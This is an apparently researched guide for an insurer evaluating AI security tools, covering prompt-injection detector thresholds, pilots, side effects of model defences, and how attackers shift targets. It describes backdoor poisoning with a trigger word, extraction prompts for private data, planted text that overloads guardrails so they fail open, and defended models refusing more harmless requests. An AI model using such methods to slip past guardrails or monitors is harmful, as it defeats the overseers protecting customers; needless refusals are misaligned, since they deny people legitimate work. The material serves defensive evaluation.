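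False alarms also cluster in particular kinds of work. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives the example of staff responding to a security incident, whose unusual actions resemble an intrusion. The insurer's false alarms may cluster in legal work. Two of the detectors that Shire and Kim trained flagged about 25% of harmless legal texts, compared with under 0.2% of medical ones. The legal texts came from the European Court of Human Rights, and one detector's rate varied widely between training runs, so the insurer's rate could differ. But if 10,000 of the insurer's items were legal letters, a 25% rate would produce 2,500 false alerts from those letters alone.

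Checking fewer things can make alerts more useful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decisions, where attacks make up a larger share. Suppose the assistant prepares 4,000 emails a month with customer files attached, and ten result from attacks. A check with the same 95% and 1% rates would raise about 40 false alerts and nine or ten true ones, so almost a fifth would be real. Staff could review all the alerts in under three hours. This check would miss the other ten attacks, so it works best if emailing files is the main way an attack could do serious harm.

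### Setting the threshold

A low share of real alerts doesn't by itself make a filter a bad purchase. If *p* is the probability that an item is an attack, *M* the average cost of a miss and *F* the cost of wrongly flagging a harmless item, flagging is worthwhile when:

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a false flag costs the insurer $5 in staff time and delay. A breach costs $200,000, and 5% of missed attacks cause one, so the average miss costs $10,000. The insurer should then review any item with more than about a one-in-2,000 chance of being an attack.

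A miss would cost much less, say $200 on average, if the assistant could email files only to addresses already on the claim. The table compares three thresholds for the same filter, assuming staff recognise every attack they review. The totals are the cost of false flags plus the cost of misses.

| Threshold | Attacks caught, of 20 | False flags | Total cost without the rule | Total cost with the rule |
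|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19 | 2,000 | $20,000 | $10,200 |
| Medium | 16 | 200 | $41,000 | $1,800 |
| High | 10 | 20 | $100,100 | $2,100 |

Without the rule, the insurer should choose the low threshold and find staff for 100 hours of reviews. Adding the rule makes the medium threshold the best choice, which requires only ten hours of reviews, so a vendor needs to know what else protects the system before recommending a threshold.

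The insurer also cannot treat the filter's score as *p*. In Shire and Kim's tests, one detector gave scores of at least 0.9 to about a third of harmless prompts chosen because they resembled attacks, so raising its threshold a little would not have cleared them. When the researchers retrained the same detector from different random starting points, the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The insurer should therefore choose a threshold by counting caught attacks and false positives on its own traffic, and check it again after each update. It should also compare products at the false-positive rate it can tolerate, because *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the models with the best overall ranking scores were not always best at low false-positive rates.

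Whether to flag or block depends on how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose that automatically blocking a genuine claim costs $60, because the customer complains or has to send it again. Without the rule about recipients, blocking at the medium threshold would cost $52,000, compared with $20,000 for reviewing flagged items at the low threshold. But if reviewers wrongly released three in ten of the attacks they saw, reviewing would cost $77,000, and automatic blocking would be cheaper. Reviewers who see about 100 false alarms for each attack may well miss that many.

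Suitability also depends on when a detector produces its score. Abbasi and colleagues tested detectors that score a session after it ends, by which time the email has been sent. Those scores can help an investigation but can't replace blocking. Emailed claims can be held for a reviewer, but visitors to a live chat probably won't wait for one.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma for intrusion detectors: acting on every alert is expensive, but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless. It analyses policies based on waiting times as an alternative. The insurer could use two thresholds, automatically blocking anything that scores above the higher one and having a person review anything that scores between the two.

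### Other conditions of fit

Two published sets of questions help buyers check the rest. NSS Labs' *AI security beyond the model* covers seven areas, including how products fail and what they log. NSS Labs, which tests security products, announced in March 2026 that it had developed the questions with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, which sell cloud and security products. *AI security beyond the model* advises buyers to demand independent testing, and NSS Labs' *Why Enterprises Need a Better Way to Evaluate AI Security* invites them to request such tests. The advice is still sound, especially that buyers should secure a contractual right to attack the product themselves. But the questions call for high accuracy and acceptable delay without giving figures, so each buyer has to set its own.

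The AI Defense Matrix suggests a shorter list of questions for prompt filters: where the product inspects traffic, which data leaves the company, and what happens to the application if the vendor's service goes down. It also recommends asking what a product was originally built to do, because about a third of the coverage claims in its maintainers' catalogue concern secondary features. The maintainers have an interest in this advice too, since they direct readers to their own catalogue.

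A product may need the right settings as well as the right position in the system. One detector in Liu's tests, Sheltron, accepts a label for the source of each text. In the second agent benchmark, it flagged 86% of harmless outputs with a generic label but only 4% with the label for tool results. A buyer who kept the default setting could reject a usable product.

File length matters as much as file type. The detectors in that study had limits of 512 to 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words), and most ignored anything beyond their limit, so they could miss an instruction on page six of a claim. Some products divide long files into segments, but each segment adds another chance of a false positive. If the false-positive rate is 0.1% per segment and errors are independent, a file with 20 segments has about a 2% chance of at least one false positive. The insurer should ask whether a vendor's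 false-positive rate is per segment, file or task.

Results in English are little evidence of how a product performs in other languages. Shire and Kim tested only single messages in English, so their figures wouldn't help an insurer with many Spanish-speaking customers. The insurer needs to test products on harmless examples and attacks in each language and format it receives, including scans and photographs.

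Added protection can make an application much slower. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026), a filter raised the share of attacks detected from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. But the median time per item rose from 0.31 seconds to 14.14, because every item that passed required three successive calls to a language model. Customers would notice that delay in a live chat, though not when emailing a claim. An agent that checked ten tool outputs in sequence would spend over two minutes waiting. Checking 200,000 items one at a time would take about 33 days, so the insurer would have to run several checks at once. NSS Labs rightly asks for measurements under production load instead of in isolation.

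The same filter can have a different false-positive rate when the model behind an assistant changes. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector of tampered memory with 13 models. In harmless sessions, the detector raised an alarm whenever the agent looked something up in its memory before sending an email. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, normally did this, and others did not. The insurer wants its assistant to look up a record before replying, so a similar rule for database searches would be useless there.

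A company that hosts its own model to keep data on its premises should look for a filter it can run locally, and check that error reports and logs stay there too.

The insurer also needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct an attack months later. NSS Labs lists the original prompt, the retrieved documents, the user's permissions, the policy version, the reply and any actions that followed. It also asks whether the log can show which instruction prevailed when two conflicted. The insurer shouldn't expect certainty about that, because a log can record the instructions and what the assistant did next, but the insurer can only infer the model's reasons.

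Someone has to act on what the product reports, including at night if the assistant runs at night. A model scanner's findings are likewise of little use to a company without engineers to investigate them. A company without such staff may be better off with a fixed rule on what the assistant may do than with a filter that finds more attacks but needs daily attention.

Finally, how a product should behave when it fails depends on how long the work can wait. The insurer can fail closed for incoming email, since delaying claims by an hour does little harm. A public chatbot with no private data might fail open, because an occasional bad answer does less harm than an outage. NSS Labs asks whether the customer can configure this behaviour and whether a failure raises an alarm. The insurer should switch the filter off during a trial to find out, especially as an attacker may deliberately overload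 it.

### Running a pilot

A pilot on the insurer's own traffic is the best way to settle many of these questions, partly because prepared tests leave things out. *BACGUARD* (2026) tested a product that stops web users from reaching data they aren't allowed to see. When the researchers used a real browser, it requested parts of the application that their prepared data had omitted. In a separate test, the product blocked none of 1,732 harmless requests, so its false-positive rate has an upper bound of 0.22%. At the insurer's volume, that rate could still mean up to 440 false blocks a month.

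A filter would have to raise no false alarms on about 30,000 harmless items, or no more than 12 on 200,000, to show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below 0.01%. A month of normal traffic is enough for this test, and staff only have to read the flagged items.

The filter should start by scoring a copy of the traffic without blocking anything. Since it protects nothing at this stage, the insurer should already have its rule about recipients in place. Staff label each flagged item as an attack or a false alarm and record its language, format and source. The insurer also measures the delay at the busiest hour. If the month is unusually quiet, the insurer should replay messages from a past storm, when customers sent many similar claims at once.

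Finding missed attacks is harder. At the medium threshold, the filter would miss four attacks among nearly 200,000 unflagged items. A random sample of 1,000 of those items would have about a 2% chance of including any of the four. If the sample contained no attacks, the insurer could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than 600 in the rest. The insurer should still take the sample, because it could reveal a large failure, such as a file format that the filter can't read.

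It should also examine items that are more likely to contain attacks, such as those with scores just below the threshold, files with text that isn't visible on the page, and any message after which the assistant tried to email an address not on the claim. This targeted sample can reveal weaknesses but can't be used to estimate the miss rate. To estimate that rate, testers can send 200 new attacks to a copy of the assistant with dummy records. If the filter caught 160, its detection rate on attacks like those would probably be between 74% and 85%.

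The insurer can then enforce the filter's decisions in stages. The requirements below are invented.

| Stage | What the filter does | Requirement for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | Records scores only | No more than 200 false flags, and 99% of checks finish within 30 seconds |
| Month 2 | Holds flagged PDFs for review | Staff review 95% within a working day and recognise nine in ten planted attacks |
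| Month 3 | Holds flagged items from every source | Staff still meet both targets, and complaints about lost claims don't rise |
| Month 4 | Blocks the highest scores and holds the rest | Fewer than one in 20 blocked items is genuine |

In month 4, staff should keep reading the blocked items, or the insurer won't know whether it is meeting the last requirement. If the filter fails at any stage, the insurer returns to the previous stage. After the insurer changes the filter or the model, the new version should score a copy of the traffic for at least a week before it replaces the old one, because the old threshold may no longer be right.

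## Checking whether defending a model against one threat weakens it against others

Because the insurer hosts an open-weight model, it could also train the model to resist attacks. This is harder to undo than installing a filter, because further training changes the weights that the model uses for everything else. A version trained to ignore injected instructions might also refuse more genuine claims or reveal more of its training data, and testing only for prompt injection would not detect either problem.

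### How resisting evasion can expose training data

Adversarial training, a defence against evasion, is the clearest example. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its average error on the training data. Adversarial training adds a step. For each example *x* with correct label *y*, the program searches for the small change δ that increases the error most, then trains the model on the altered example:

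min over θ of the average, over all (*x*, *y*), of [max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*)]

Here ε is the largest change allowed to any part of the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The model learns to give the same answer for everything close to a training example. It learns this only around those examples, so it may respond differently to others.

An attacker can use that difference for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a company had trained a fraud model only on people it had investigated, a successful attack would reveal that someone had been under investigation.

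Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured the effect on image classifiers. Their simplest attack guesses that a picture was in the training data if the model is very confident about its label. Another version alters the picture, as adversarial training does, before checking the confidence. Half of the test cases were training pictures, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are their results for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour pictures.

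| | Undefended model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered test pictures labelled correctly | 95% | 87% |
| Altered test pictures labelled correctly | 0% | 47% |
| Altered training pictures labelled correctly | 0% | 96% |
| Correct guesses about membership, best attack | 57% | 76% |

The defence made the model harder to fool, but the gap between 96% and 47% gave the attacker a way to tell training pictures from others. The attacker's advantage, measured as twice the improvement over random guessing, rose from 14.9% to 51.3%. The attack also worked better when the researchers trained the model to withstand larger changes, which makes it more likely that the defence caused the leak.

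Three defences with mathematical guarantees were an exception on pictures of clothing. Against them, the attacker guessed correctly only 50% to 53% of the time, compared with 57% for the undefended model. The defended models had learned the training data poorly, so they behaved much the same on it as on new data. When Song and colleagues used one of the methods on a small part of CIFAR10, which the model could learn, correct guesses rose from 71.5% to as much as 78.5%.

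An average can also hide serious leaks. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, warned that earlier tests might have severely underestimated the risk, partly because they reported only averages over all records. An attacker who can identify a few people with near certainty does real harm, even if he can only guess about everyone else.

### Predicting side effects

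Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024), in *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, tried to explain side effects like this one. They conjecture that overfitting and memorisation are the underlying causes. Overfitting is the gap between a model's accuracy on its training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns a single record, *i*:

mem(*i*) = Pr[correct on *i*, if trained with *i*] − Pr[correct on *i*, if trained without *i*]

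A value near 1 means that the model gets the record right only because it trained on it.

They list eight factors that influence one or both. Four describe the training data: its size, how many rare cases it contains, the number of input attributes, and whether the model relies on attributes that stay informative when conditions change. Three describe the result of training: how smoothly the error varies, how easily an attacker can use the outputs to tell groups of records or models apart, and how far records lie from the boundary between two answers. The last is the model's capacity, roughly its number of parameters.

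To predict a side effect, an evaluator looks for a factor connected to both the defence and the other risk. For example, adversarial training makes a model's outputs for training records easier to distinguish from its outputs for other records. Membership inference depends on that difference, so adversarial training should increase the risk of membership inference.

The factors often conflict. For adversarial training and membership inference, the framework lists six common factors, four of which point to a lower risk. Duddu and colleagues tell evaluators to resolve such conflicts by using expert knowledge to decide which factor dominates. That is easier when someone has already measured the effect. The framework can help evaluators decide what to test, but they still need to run the tests.

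Their survey compares seven defences with eight risks. Here are some of the side effects they found in published research.

| Defence | Other risks that rose | Other risks that fell |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, reconstruction of training records, unequal accuracy across classes | False accusations of model theft |
| Removing outliers to prevent poisoning | Membership inference, inference of private attributes, bias against minorities | Evasion |
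| Differential privacy | Evasion, unequal accuracy across groups | Inference of the training data's overall make-up |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Evasion, poisoning, membership inference | Inference of private attributes |
| Explaining each decision | Evasion, model theft, membership inference | None |

Some entries in the table have exceptions. Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model, usually by adding noise during training. One study found that it could also make models harder to fool if the developer chose the right settings. In other cases, models only appeared resistant because their gradients had become useless to standard attacks.

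Duddu and colleagues identified 14 pairs of defences and threats that nobody had studied, and tested two of them. For one pair, they predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. On census data with ten attributes per person, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted, while the model's accuracy fell from 84% to 78%. With 20 or 30 attributes, the defence had almost no effect on the attack.

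They also predicted that explanations of a model's decisions would reveal the make-up of its training data. An attacker who saw only the explanations tried to tell whether women made up 50% or 10% of the training data. The attacker was right 65% to 81% of the time with 15 attributes, depending on the explanation method, and 50% to 60% of the time with 35. This shows that explanations can leak information, but the experiment compared the attacker only with random guessing. An attacker would normally see the model's predictions too, and the experiment didn't measure how much more the explanations reveal.

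### Measuring before and after

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes Amulet, an open-source Python library for testing whether a defence against one threat weakens a model against others. An evaluator trains a model without the defence and attacks it, then trains the same kind of model on the same data with the defence, repeats the attack with the same settings, and compares the results. Because the attacks have similar interfaces, an evaluator who has tested a defence against evasion can check its effect on membership inference with a few more lines of code.

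The library covers eight risks to security, privacy and fairness. For evasion, it measures accuracy on altered inputs. For membership inference, its measures include the share of training records that an attacker correctly identifies while mislabeling only 1% of other records as training data. This measure addresses the problem with averages.

Waheed and colleagues used Amulet to check whether differential privacy also protects a language model against backdoors. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, to label sentences as positive or negative. In some of the 67,349 training sentences, they inserted the trigger "cf" and changed the label to the one the attacker wanted. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's label to test sentences containing the trigger, averaged over five runs. Here ε measures privacy rather than the size of a change, and a lower ε means stronger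 protection.

| Poisoned sentences | No defence | Differential privacy, ε = 8 | Differential privacy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | 100% | 55% | 50% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

So a defence against privacy attacks also reduced the risk from poisoning, but only when the attacker controlled few records. Differential privacy limits the influence of each record, but the model can still learn a backdoor if enough records contain it. The defence would have looked excellent against backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned sentences, and useless in one with only 3,367. Differential privacy also reduced accuracy by up to 2.0 percentage points at ε = 8, and by up to 7.6 at ε = 1.

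The results for six sentences show why one training run isn't enough. In a parallel experiment with the same attack and no defence, the success rate ranged from 2% to 34% across runs. An evaluator who compared an undefended run with a high success rate to a defended run with a low one could credit the defence with a difference that was due to chance.

Another experiment tested whether adversarial training makes private attributes easier to infer. On photographs of faces, an attacker's accuracy at guessing race rose from 66.8% to 72.4% at one training strength. The standard errors were 4.1 and 2.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +15 points. At the highest strength, accuracy fell back to 67.8%, and Waheed and colleagues sensibly don't claim to have settled the question.

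They are less cautious about model theft, suggesting that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy because, on most datasets, copies agreed with the original more often as the training became stronger. But they didn't report how well the attack copied an undefended model in that experiment. In a separate experiment on the same census data, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals 99.1% of the time, compared with 95.3% to 98.3% for the adversarially trained models. The two experiments may not be comparable, because their undefended models had different accuracies, but the higher agreement for undefended models is reason enough to doubt the claimed increase.

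### When two defences conflict

Two defences can also interfere with each other, even if neither raises other risks when used alone. Duddu and colleagues cite research in which watermarking conflicts with adversarial training and with differential privacy. A watermark here is a set of secret inputs that the owner trains the model to answer in an unusual way. If a suspected copy gives the same answers, the owner has evidence of theft.

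Most watermarks work like backdoors, so the Llama experiment suggests how severe the conflict with differential privacy could be. A trigger planted in 67 records worked 99% of the time without differential privacy and 2% of the time with it at the stricter setting. Waheed and colleagues planted the trigger as an attack and didn't test a watermark, but a watermark of similar size and design would probably have failed too. A company that added both defences might wrongly believe it could still prove theft.

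Safeguards outside the model can also combine badly. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their stack of safeguards refused more harmless prompts than measurements of each safeguard alone had suggested.

To find a conflict, an evaluator needs four versions of the model: one with neither defence, one with each defence alone, and one with both. If *r* is the success rate of an attack, the interaction between defences A and B is:

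(*r*AB − *r*B) − (*r*A − *r*neither)

This is the effect of A when B is present, minus its effect when B is absent. A positive result means that A reduces the attack less when B is present. The result needs careful interpretation, because if B already stops nearly every attack, A has little left to reduce. Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, so an evaluator would have to write that part.

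### Evidence from language models

The broadest evidence on language models comes from *One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025), which compared 32 defended models, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, to the versions they were made from. The defences targeted harmful answers, social bias or leaks of private data. For each model, the researchers measured six risks that the defence wasn't meant to change.

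Meng and colleagues set aside comparisons where the risk was close to zero. Of the remaining 166, 128 (77%) showed a statistically significant change. The other risk rose in 83 and fell in 45. Most of this imbalance comes from 14 models that other researchers had published, where 41 risks rose and eight fell. In the 18 models that Meng and colleagues trained themselves under more controlled conditions, 42 rose and 37 fell, so a side effect was nearly as likely to be good as bad.

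Refusals of harmless requests followed the same pattern. Among 12 of the researchers' own models, defended against bias or privacy leaks, six refused harmless requests more often than before and six less often. Among nine published models with such defences, eight refused more often, one of them about twice as often. The study doesn't report these refusals for models defended against harmful answers, where a buyer would most expect a change.

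General ability hardly suffered, with none of the 18 models losing more than 2.4 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge and problem-solving. But an exam score is weak evidence that an assistant still handles a confused customer's claim correctly, and Meng and colleagues use MMLU only to rule out severe damage.

Two defences with the same purpose can have different effects on data leakage. Training three models on examples of preferred answers to make them safer reduced the rate at which they gave out real email addresses by 13% to 29%. Safe Unlearning, which is meant to remove harmful knowledge from a model, didn't reduce that rate in any of the three, and increased it by 60% in a published model based on Mistral.

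A simple test would have missed that increase, because the Mistral model behaved as before when asked directly for private information. The leak appeared only under an extraction attack, which gave the model a person's name and an unfinished sentence such as "the email address of [name] is". In a smaller Llama model with the same defence, direct questions suggested that privacy had improved, but the extraction attack showed that it had worsened.

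The effects also varied between models. A defence against privacy leaks made the smallest Llama model 35% more likely to comply with harmful requests, but made a larger Llama model 12% less likely to comply and a Gemma model 16% less likely. These are relative changes, so a large percentage can mean only a few extra failures. All the models are much smaller than leading commercial ones, and extrapolating to larger models would be unwise because the results reversed between models of 1 and 8 billion parameters.

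The statistical tests show that particular pairs of models differ, but not that the same defence would have the same effect if someone trained the model again. The five runs behind each comparison repeated the questions with different random choices of words, and the researchers don't report training each defended model five times. Chance alone could have produced about eight significant results in 166 tests, far fewer than the 128 found.

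Any further training can change a model. Meng and colleagues tested this in four cases where a risk had risen after a defence was applied, by giving the original model a similar amount of ordinary training on mathematics problems. In one case, the defence had raised compliance with harmful requests by 56%, while the mathematics training raised it by 20%. In two others, the mathematics training reduced the risk that the defence had raised. The defences seem to have had an effect of their own, but a comparison with the original model alone would have overstated it in some cases.

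As a possible remedy, they identified internal units whose activity affected the target risk and another risk in opposite directions, and kept the associated parameters fixed while training the defence. In five cases chosen for their side effects, this offset between 35% and 196% of the increase in the other risk. A figure over 100% means the risk ended up lower than it was before the defence. The defences still met the original target, but the method needs trials on cases that weren't chosen this way.

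None of these experiments tested training against prompt injection, which is what the insurer wants most.

### Testing the insurer's model

Suppose the insurer plans to train its model further on past claims and is considering adding examples that teach it to ignore injected instructions. The insurer should train some versions with those examples and some without, using the same base model, claims and amount of training. The versions without the defence show the effect of ordinary training alone.

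It then lists every risk that the change could plausibly affect. Past claims contain private information, so the list should include membership inference and extraction attacks. Testing for those two attacks would matter much less if the insurer removed all customer details from the training data and let the assistant look them up when needed. The list should also include jailbreaks, refusals of genuine claims and errors in handling them. Testers should adapt their attacks to each version, as they would for a filter.

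The insurer trains five pairs of models. Both models in a pair start from the same random settings, but only one gets the defence. The invented results below are averages over the five pairs.

| Measure | Without defence | With defence | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection goals achieved within 50 tries | 40% | 22% | −18 (−25 to −11) |
| Genuine items refused | 1.2% | 2.0% | +0.8 (+0.1 to +1.5) |
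| Customer details recovered by extraction | 3.0% | 4.0% | +1.0 (−1.5 to +3.5) |
| Claims handled correctly | 91% | 90% | −1 (−2.5 to +0.5) |

The interval for refusals comes from the differences within the five pairs, which were 0.4, 1.1, 0.2, 1.5 and 0.8 points. Their mean is 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.23. With only five pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors on each side of the mean, or about 0.65 points.

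The defence clearly helps against injection, but at 200,000 items a month, the model would refuse about 1,600 more genuine items. For extraction, the difference isn't statistically significant, but the interval includes an increase from 3.0% to 6.5%, so the insurer can't conclude that the defence is harmless. It should decide beforehand how large an increase it would accept, and keep testing until the interval excludes anything larger. If it would accept an increase of one percentage point, it needs more pairs of models or a larger extraction test.

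A company that buys a finished model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can compare the exact version it would install with the vendor's undefended version, if the vendor will supply one. This comparison is enough to decide whether to install that version, but it doesn't predict how the next one will behave. The company therefore has to repeat all the tests for each new version, including those for risks the vendor says its changes don't address.

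## Checking whether a security tool moves risk to other parts of the system

A filter or scanner doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause the side effects of retraining, but it can raise risk elsewhere in the company. Attackers may attack the tool itself or switch to an entry point it doesn't guard. Employees may become careless because the tool is there, or stop reading its alerts. The tool may also hold so much data and so many permissions that a break-in at its vendor would do more harm than the attacks the tool stops.

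To find out whether the filter has made it safer, the insurer has to compare successful attacks across the whole company before and after installation.

### When attackers aim at the tool

Many newer guardrails are language models that write an analysis before they approve or block each of an agent's actions, and the agent has to wait while they do. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) showed that text planted in a web page or document can make this analysis run far longer than normal. The attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, which anyone who files a claim with the insurer can do.

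In tests of guardrails by themselves, the planted text increased the number of tokens 13- to 63-fold across eight models, including commercial ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were small, older ones (GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku), so current flagship models might behave differently. It isn't clear whether a more capable guardrail would help or hurt. Zhou and colleagues say that stronger reasoning models write even longer analyses, but in their test on web pages, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 slowed down only sevenfold, compared with 28-fold for GPT-4o mini.

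The longest delay occurred in a system of several agents, where one check took 731 seconds instead of about five, or 148 times as long as normal. Attacks by the same route took an average of eight times the normal time, or roughly 40 seconds. At that average, if the insurer's filter checked one item at a time, the stranger's 500 messages would occupy it for about five and a half hours, and everyone else's claims would have to wait. When several agents shared one guardrail in the tests, a single poisoned agent cut the system's throughput by 23% and made the others wait about two minutes.

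A time limit on checks prevents endless waiting, but the insurer then has to decide whether to allow or block an unchecked action. Zhou and colleagues tested a 30-second limit on a shopping agent. When the guardrail failed open, allowing unchecked actions, the agent completed a purchase in 11 steps, ten of which went unchecked because the check timed out. When it failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent finished three of ten tasks instead of five. The drop in finished tasks could be chance, but the blocked actions are clear evidence that the guardrail disrupted the agent's work.

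The user wanted the purchase, so that test shows a loss of protection rather than a theft. In a separate experiment, an overloaded guardrail passed malicious content it would normally have blocked. Zhou and colleagues don't give a success rate for this and describe it as a plausible consequence of failing open.

An ordinary injection detector gave the planted text a score below 0.001, so putting a second filter in front of the first wouldn't have helped. A guardrail trained to give very short verdicts slowed down only when the researchers also forced it to keep writing after it would normally have stopped. The insurer should therefore prefer a filter with short verdicts and limit how much of the filter's capacity one sender can use. It should also run the rule about email recipients as a separate program, so that a timeout in the filter doesn't switch off both controls.

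An older attack makes a safeguard block legitimate users. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this on models from 2024 and earlier. With full access to Llama Guard 3, they found strings, often only about 30 characters long, that, when added to the end of safe requests, made it block over 97% of them. Without that access, their attack made Llama Guard 3 block up to 87% of safe requests, but GPT-4o less than 16%.

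These attacks required changing the template that a user's software adds to every request, for example through a software flaw or a phishing email. An attacker with that much access could do worse things, although this attack might go unnoticed for longer. The stranger who sends the insurer a claim can't change the template, so he would normally block only his own claim. He could do more harm if the assistant read his text alongside many claims, for example in a shared list of repair prices.

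Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences against the attack. Both made the attack less successful, but they reduced the safeguard's detection rate for harmful requests to below 30% and raised its false-positive rate above 10%.

### When attackers go elsewhere

Criminologists have tested for decades whether security only moves attacks elsewhere, as some people argue. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. Crime had moved in 26% of the 574 observations in those evaluations, and in 27%, crime that the measure did not target also fell.

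The 26% is the share of observations with some displacement, not the share of crimes that moved. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare the increase in crime nearby with the reduction in the protected area. When crime did move, the increase tended to be smaller than the reduction. So risk does not always move for these crimes, though researchers can only find displacement where they look.

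Card fraud shows a larger shift. British banks introduced chip cards with PINs in the mid-2000s, making it harder to use a stolen or copied card in a shop. According to APACS, the payments industry's trade body at the time, fraud by phone, post and internet rose from about £151 million in 2004 to £328 million in 2008. Total card fraud fell from £505 million in 2004 to £427 million in 2006, then rose to £610 million in 2008. Online shopping also grew quickly in those years, so some of the increase would have happened anyway.

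The insurer's attackers probably resemble card fraudsters more than burglars. Someone whose email fails can paste the same text into a web form, whereas a burglar who moves to another neighbourhood has to travel and learn the area. But moving from email to a phone scam takes different skills, and many attackers will give up or try another insurer. Attacks on that other insurer still harm society, but they don't appear in the first insurer's records.

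Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, analyse how an attacker responds to better defences. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. Here the defender first pays for two abilities: finding and fixing a weakness before anyone exploits it, at rate *m*, and ending a compromise after it starts, at rate μ. The attacker then chooses his effort, *a*. If each unit of effort adds *r* to the rate at which he finds the weakness, his chance of finding it first is:

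Pr[compromise] = *ra* / (*ra* + *m*)

A compromise lasts 1/μ on average. If it earns the attacker *v* per unit of time, and each unit of effort costs him *c*, his expected profit is:

(*v*/μ) × *ra* / (*ra* + *m*) − *ca*

His most profitable level of effort is:

*a** = (1/*r*) × [√(*vrm* / (*c*μ)) − *m*]

If this is zero or less, which happens when *m*μ is at least *vr*/*c*, the attacker doesn't attack. The defender can therefore deter him by finding weaknesses faster, ending compromises faster, or both. Here are some results with *r*, *c* and μ set to 1 and *v* set to 4, as in Majumdar and Chavan's illustrative baseline.

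| Defender's discovery rate, *m* | Attacker's effort | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2.25 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% |

From the first row to the second, the attacker makes more attempts but succeeds less often. A rise in attempts after the insurer installs its filter would therefore not show that the filter made things worse.

The model has only one weakness, so the attacker cannot move his effort elsewhere. Suppose he faces several entry points, each with its own copy of the model, and effort costs the same at all of them. If email were hardened, he would not put more effort into the web portal, because he would already be putting in as much as was profitable. He would redirect effort only if something linked the entry points, such as limited time or a goal that needs only one success. Both apply to the insurer's stranger, who has ten working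 days and wants one customer's file, so the insurer should expect at least some redirection.

Majumdar and Chavan also calculate how many rounds of testing it takes to remove every weakness. If there are *N* possible attacks, and each round has at least a probability ε of finding any given unfixed one, the probability that any remain after *t* rounds is at most *N*(1 − ε)^*t*. With 1,000 attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one in each round, the insurer would need 194 rounds to be 95% sure of having fixed them all.

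This result assumes that every repair works, that no update undoes an earlier repair, and that the set of possible attacks stays the same. Anthropic's updated safeguard didn't meet the second condition, since it missed some attacks it had previously caught. If the insurer keeps adding tools and channels, some attacks may always remain, even if testing eventually leads to a fix for each one.

Other research shows why an attacker may find another part of the system to attack. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, added security instructions to the role description of every agent in a team. They tested the change against an attack in which web pages trick two agents into handing a task back and forth until the program crashes. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack succeeded in 12 of 12 runs before the change and one of 12 after it. Successes fell from ten to eight with GPT-5.2 and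 from seven to five with GPT-5.4, but both of these drops could easily be chance.

Each agent had instructions to watch for suspicious content, but no single step in this attack looks suspicious. Chu argues that such failures come from the way agents interact, so hardening each agent separately isn't enough. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that defences for individual components can't handle every risk in an agent system. Malla and Siby's results show that local hardening can leave openings, but they don't show how often attackers look for them, because the experiment used fixed attacks and nobody in it chose between targets.

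### When people relax or stop reading

A tool can make people worse at catching the attacks it misses. In Bono's phishing trial, the assistant's wrong labels raised analysts' miss rate on the mislabeled emails from 17% to 46%.

The assistant could still be worth having. Suppose it sees 100 malicious emails and labels 30 of them harmless. At Bono's rates, analysts would miss about 14 of those 30, nine more than they would without the assistant. If analysts act on every correct warning, the assistant helps only if they would otherwise have missed more than nine of the other 70, or about 12%. If it labels only ten of the 100 harmless, that threshold falls to about 3%. The insurer therefore needs to know how well its staff catch malicious emails without the assistant, which vendors rarely measure.

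Requests for approval can also give a false sense of security. The paid testers in Anthropic's study might have blocked so few dangerous commands because of approval fatigue, but also because they lacked expertise or had nothing of their own at risk. To isolate the effect of fatigue, the insurer would have to measure the same reviewers over time.

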